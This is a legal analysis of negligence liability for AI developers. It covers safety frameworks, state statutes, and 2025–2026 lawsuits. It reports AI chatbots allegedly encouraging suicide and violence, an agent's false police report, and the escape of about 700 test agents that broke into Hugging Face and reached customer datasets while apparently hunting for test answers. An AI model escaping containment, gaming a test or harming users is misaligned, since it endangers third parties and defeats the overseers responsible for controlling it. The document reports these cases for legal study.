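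An unusual weakness of the survey is that ChatGPT wrote the first draft, working from the researchers' case summaries and outlines. It also looked for further patterns in that material and drafted the chapter on AI. The researchers checked its work, partly by asking it whether it was making anything up, and then revised the text. At least one error survived, in a footnote that combines two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into one that doesn't exist. Anyone relying on a citation should look it up. The central finding is safer because it matches section 13 of the Restatement and the decisions from Indiana, California and Massachusetts.

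The surveyed decisions do not support treating a voluntary standard as binding. Some advocates of AI standards argue that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, already have legal force because American courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common. This is true if legal force means that a jury may hear about the standard, and a company that ignored the framework would have to explain why. But the same focus on reasonableness lets a defendant argue that the standard required too much or did not address the risk in question.

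### California and New York make the promises enforceable

In 2025 two states gave published frameworks legal force by statute. One of them, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

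New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. As amended, it imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general will enforce the act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. If a promised test costs $2 million and the penalty for skipping it is at most $1 million, a company that considers only the penalty saves money by breaking its promise. The possibility of paying damages therefore still matters, but neither statute gives injured people a right to sue under it.

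A victim could instead bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the violation as evidence. California's version of negligence per se would presume that the developer was negligent, but only if the violation caused the injury and SB 53 was meant to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. Ramakrishnan notes that the California legislature mentioned in its findings the need for developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models," which would help show that the law was meant to promote safety as well as require paperwork. But SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer would argue that the legislature did not intend it to protect a single injured patient.

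Judges might also hesitate because each developer writes its own framework. If breaking it created a presumption of negligence, the company that promised the most would be held to the strictest legal standard, the result Boehm wanted to avoid in *Wright*. A court could prevent this by treating the violation as ordinary evidence, as Massachusetts already does with safety statutes. In August 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, the state's highest court held that violating a safety statute can be evidence that a defendant breached an existing duty but can't create a new duty unless the legislature clearly says so.

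Federal law could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Even a federal AI law that overrode both statutes might still allow negligence suits because, as Hurwitz and Lu explain, courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has displaced state tort law unless it has said so clearly.

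### When a developer weakens its promise

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The new version then becomes the enforceable one. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the newsletter writer Gallagher blames competition for such retreats, since a company that pauses falls behind rivals that don't. She adds that companies write their own safety rules and then judge whether they have followed them.

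Withdrawing a promise does not directly lower the standard of care because, on Boehm's reasoning, a company's policy can neither raise nor lower its legal duty. Withdrawal does rule out some claims, since a customer who bought after the change can't say the old promise deceived them, and nobody can reasonably rely on a promise they know has been withdrawn.

The old version could still be evidence of what the company knew and what it thought it could do. If a developer had run a security test for two years and then dropped the requirement, a plaintiff could show that the test was practical and ask what had changed. A promise to pause is weaker evidence, because a company that has never had to pause has not shown that it could afford to. Anthropic could also say that it had reconsidered whether pausing alone would make anyone safer. A jury might accept that explanation, but it would first hear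 that the company had once considered a pause the right response to inadequate safeguards.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A plaintiff could hold OpenAI to each of these conditions, and could use the public acknowledgment to show when the company knowingly reduced a safeguard it had been able to provide.

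However, OpenAI would have a serious argument about causation. If a rival's model could do the same damage with fewer safeguards, the criminal might have used that one instead, in which case keeping the old safeguard would not have saved the victim. The plaintiff would need evidence that this criminal would not have switched, perhaps because the rival's model was worse at the particular task.

Clauses like this one could also affect the whole industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them weaken their standards together over time. If four of five developers dropped a safeguard because the fifth never had it, the safeguard would no longer be customary, but their past use of it would still be evidence that it was possible. The four would have to explain why a rival's carelessness made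 it unreasonable to keep the safeguard.

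## How lawsuits and later scholarship tested the argument in 2025 and 2026

The primer was mostly about large-scale damage, such as a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help. The first major group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models came instead from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or a relative, often by encouraging suicide. By early December 2026, none of the best-known cases had produced a verdict on whether a developer took reasonable care. Much of what the plaintiffs allege as evidence of carelessness concerns the developer's own plans and promises.

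### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, reported that Conway also kept the company's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google knew of the chatbot's dangers and gave Character Technologies significant help.

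That ruling did not depend on industry practice or the company's promises. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not have to find out how other chatbot companies protected teenagers. Ramakrishnan cites her order as initial evidence that victims of egregious chatbot behavior will find enough proof of negligence to reach a jury. The order is weak evidence of that, because Garcia had not yet needed to prove anything.

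In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury will decide in those cases what a careful company would have done. Other judges can still cite Judge Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

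Their allegations about testing come close to the primer's subject. The Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day. They say this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week," and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Ramakrishnan found similar allegations in many other suits against OpenAI over suicides and killings.

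In that allegation, the Raines judge OpenAI's care against its own plan, so they don't need to know how long Google or Anthropic tested their models. California's decision in *Dillenbeck* would help them, because it lets a jury treat an employer's safety rule as evidence of what care requires. But a schedule is weaker evidence than a rule, because OpenAI could say that it found a faster way to run the same tests. Proof that competitors routinely spent months on comparable tests would make that explanation harder to believe.

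The Raines also allege that OpenAI used its technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is a feasibility argument, like the one about safety glass in *Trimarco*, but the comparison is with another part of the same product. OpenAI could answer that a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognize than a person in danger.

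In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release. Both sides treat testing as something a careful developer does, but they disagree about how much OpenAI did. The Raines must still show that more testing would have made a difference. A month of red-teaming, like a week of it, might miss a problem that appears only in very long conversations.

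Industry custom could enter the case through safeguards that detect distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who kills himself after a model supplies information about suicide, when the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected his state of mind. He adds that several developers now have such monitoring. If competitors adopted it after Adam Raine's death, however, their use of it is weak evidence of what was customary before.

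On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. The state's highest court has held that this bar does not apply to strict products liability claims, and the Raines have pleaded both negligence and strict products liability.

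The case has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* reported in February 2026 that a judge had approved a request to coordinate 12 suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases share questions of law and fact and will proceed together in San Francisco. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

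Some of these plaintiffs may not need custom to establish breach. According to the plaintiffs, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases discussed in their motion rely on negligence per se, which depends on a statute rather than custom.

### Other claims against OpenAI

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the parallel state cases would not resolve all the claims, so the ruling has no bearing on what careful development involves.

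OpenAI has challenged foreseeability more directly in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The primer's argument about foreseeable misuse fits this case only partly. Evidence that other developers had built safeguards against users who plan violence would help show that the general danger was foreseeable, but not that OpenAI could have identified this gunman.

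State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists common-law negligence among the suit's ten counts. Eight more states sued on October 14. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. Eight courts may therefore reach different conclusions about nearly the same allegations.

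### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. He said it involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

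Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. He did not plead negligence, so a court could decide for either side without ruling on the standard of care.

Bonta's factual allegations would still suit a negligence case. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

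In the complaint's introduction, Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct with its own commitments and does not mention other developers' practices. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies and misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. He also says that during experiments it deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. OpenAI might reply that it can't measure a model's capabilities with the safeguards on. That would explain why it removed them, but a jury could still expect stronger containment in their place.

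In OpenAI's public response, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As a defense to negligence, this could hurt OpenAI. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that an entire industry should have prevented a danger it tolerated, and if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it was a surprise. The argument would help OpenAI more if it could show that its competitors used no better containment and that nothing better was practical.

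Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, so their suit may also end without a ruling on reasonable care.

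Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. No court had tested any of these allegations by early December 2026.

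Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had listed careless development as an example of negligence in the May 2024 Lawfare article. The break-in is closer to that example than to the usual one of a criminal misusing a released model. OpenAI had not released these models, and by Bonta's account the harm came from how the company tested them.

An ordinary negligence suit by Hugging Face could still fail. Negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and the cost of investigating a break-in and repairing the damage might not qualify.

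### What Ramakrishnan would change in negligence law

Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem." His examples are a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to her sexually. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them, which would include hacking. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, so a court would have to extend the duty to internal use, which fits his view that negligence law should cover risky internal deployments.

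He also proposes a way to make breach easier to prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury could infer from that behavior alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference for accidents that normally happen only through negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful.

This proposal would change the role of industry custom. A plaintiff could reach a jury without evidence of what competitors did, while a developer would need such evidence to defend itself. The developer's own documents could also matter more, because one definition of a malfunction he considers is behavior that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Justice Boehm's worry in *Wright* would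 apply here, since the company with the most detailed description would give plaintiffs the most material to use against it.

Strict liability would also relieve plaintiffs of proving breach, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would discourage useful work. Suppose someone asks a model for code that could be used in an attack but probably won't be. Most people who ask would use the code harmlessly, but a developer that had to pay for every attack and received only part of the benefit would have a strong reason to refuse. Weil answers that governments can subsidize socially useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to refuse this request. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design or run one.

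He also considers a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally not applied strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, and the Restatement excludes activities in common use. That exclusion would become harder to avoid as more companies build dangerous models. Products liability usually requires a sale or commercial distribution, so it would probably not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

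Ramakrishnan likes the flexibility of negligence law, but that flexibility can hurt victims. He accepts that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early so that fear of lawsuits does not keep useful models off the market. A plaintiff with good evidence that a developer ignored industry practice might then lose before a jury heard it.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for risks

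Despite this defense of negligence, Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern advanced AI. The Lawfare article had already warned that companies might avoid creating records that could help plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan adds that society depends heavily on those same companies to discover new dangers and tell others about them.

California's case supports the worry up to a point. Bonta uses OpenAI's own count of more than 80 incidents against it, which he could not have done if the company had kept no count. But he also blames OpenAI for monitoring its tests so poorly that an outsider had to report the attack. Not knowing about the attack gave OpenAI little protection once a victim had noticed it. Ignorance would protect a company more when a danger has not yet hurt anyone, which is when an investigation would be most useful.

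Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private litigation has helped start car recalls, and plaintiffs who have to prove fault look for information like the claims that GPT-4o's testing was shortened. However, such information usually comes out after an injury.

In a September 2024 op-ed, he favored tort law over regulation for governing AI. In a 2026 article, he called for regulation "urgently," mainly because companies that fear liability may avoid investigating and disclosing risks. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers look for dangers and reduce them. He would keep tort law as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. He wrote the 2026 article alone, and these views are his, not Smith's or Downey's.

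### How sure a developer must be that courts will approve

Ramakrishnan argues that when a disaster could bankrupt a company, even a modestly better chance of escaping liability gives it a significant reason to be careful. In his first example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion in damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

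If the developer has $500 billion, its expected loss is $5 billion either way. Suppose that under negligence law, the safer release gives it a 10 percent chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and the riskier one gives it none. That chance is worth $500 million, which is a real incentive but not enough if the riskier release would earn $1 billion more.

The incentive is much weaker for the developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible $200 billion disaster. Its advanced safety program costs $40 million more than the basic one and saves it $25 million in expected losses even if courts give the program no credit. To justify the program, the prospect of court approval would have to be worth more than the remaining $15 million. Certain approval is worth $25 million, so the developer would need to think its chance of approval was above 60 percent.

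The comprehensive program is too expensive for this company even if courts are certain to approve it. If courts also required that program, it would be the cheapest choice only for a developer with more than $30 billion in assets. These calculations assume that the developer cares only about expected cost, that courts never excuse the basic program, and that victims always sue after a disaster and can prove causation. Concern for its reputation could make a real company more careful, while doubts about causation would make it less careful.

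### Whether meeting a standard should be a complete defense

A legislature could remove the uncertainty with a safe harbor, which shields a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage.

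The main appeal of legal protection is its certainty. The developer with $5 billion would choose the advanced program if it guaranteed protection. Legal protection can also keep useful products available. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from many lawsuits.

The usual reply is that compliance should remain evidence that a jury can weigh, as it is under section 13 of the Restatement. The advanced program leaves a 0.5 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster, or $1 billion in expected harm. With a safe harbor, the victims would recover nothing from the developer, which would have no financial reason to reduce the risk further. A plaintiff could also no longer use the rule of *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the approved standard was too low.

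For now the reply is stronger, because a safe harbor makes most sense when experts know which precautions work, and AI developers are still finding out. A containment standard written before July 2026 might not have required anyone to watch for hundreds of test agents working together. In a 2016 article that Ramakrishnan cites, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed a middle course, with strict liability for AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe and ordinary negligence claims for certified AI. Certification would benefit a developer but still leave its victims a remedy.

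### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, is also working on these questions. In 2024 it announced a project that its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes as a set of principles for courts, the industry and regulators. The law professor Mark Geistfeld explained that the Institute chose principles over a Restatement because there were not yet enough court decisions to restate. He and Ramakrishnan are drafting the text as the project's reporters.

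The project covers bodily injury and property damage. That would include a suicide like Adam Raine's but not a chatbot's fraud or a child's purely emotional distress, so the project may leave most of the "black hole" unaddressed. One of its reporters is among negligence law's main defenders, which could influence the drafts, although his article does not represent the Institute's position. The project is still under way, so judges in the current cases have no finished version to consult.
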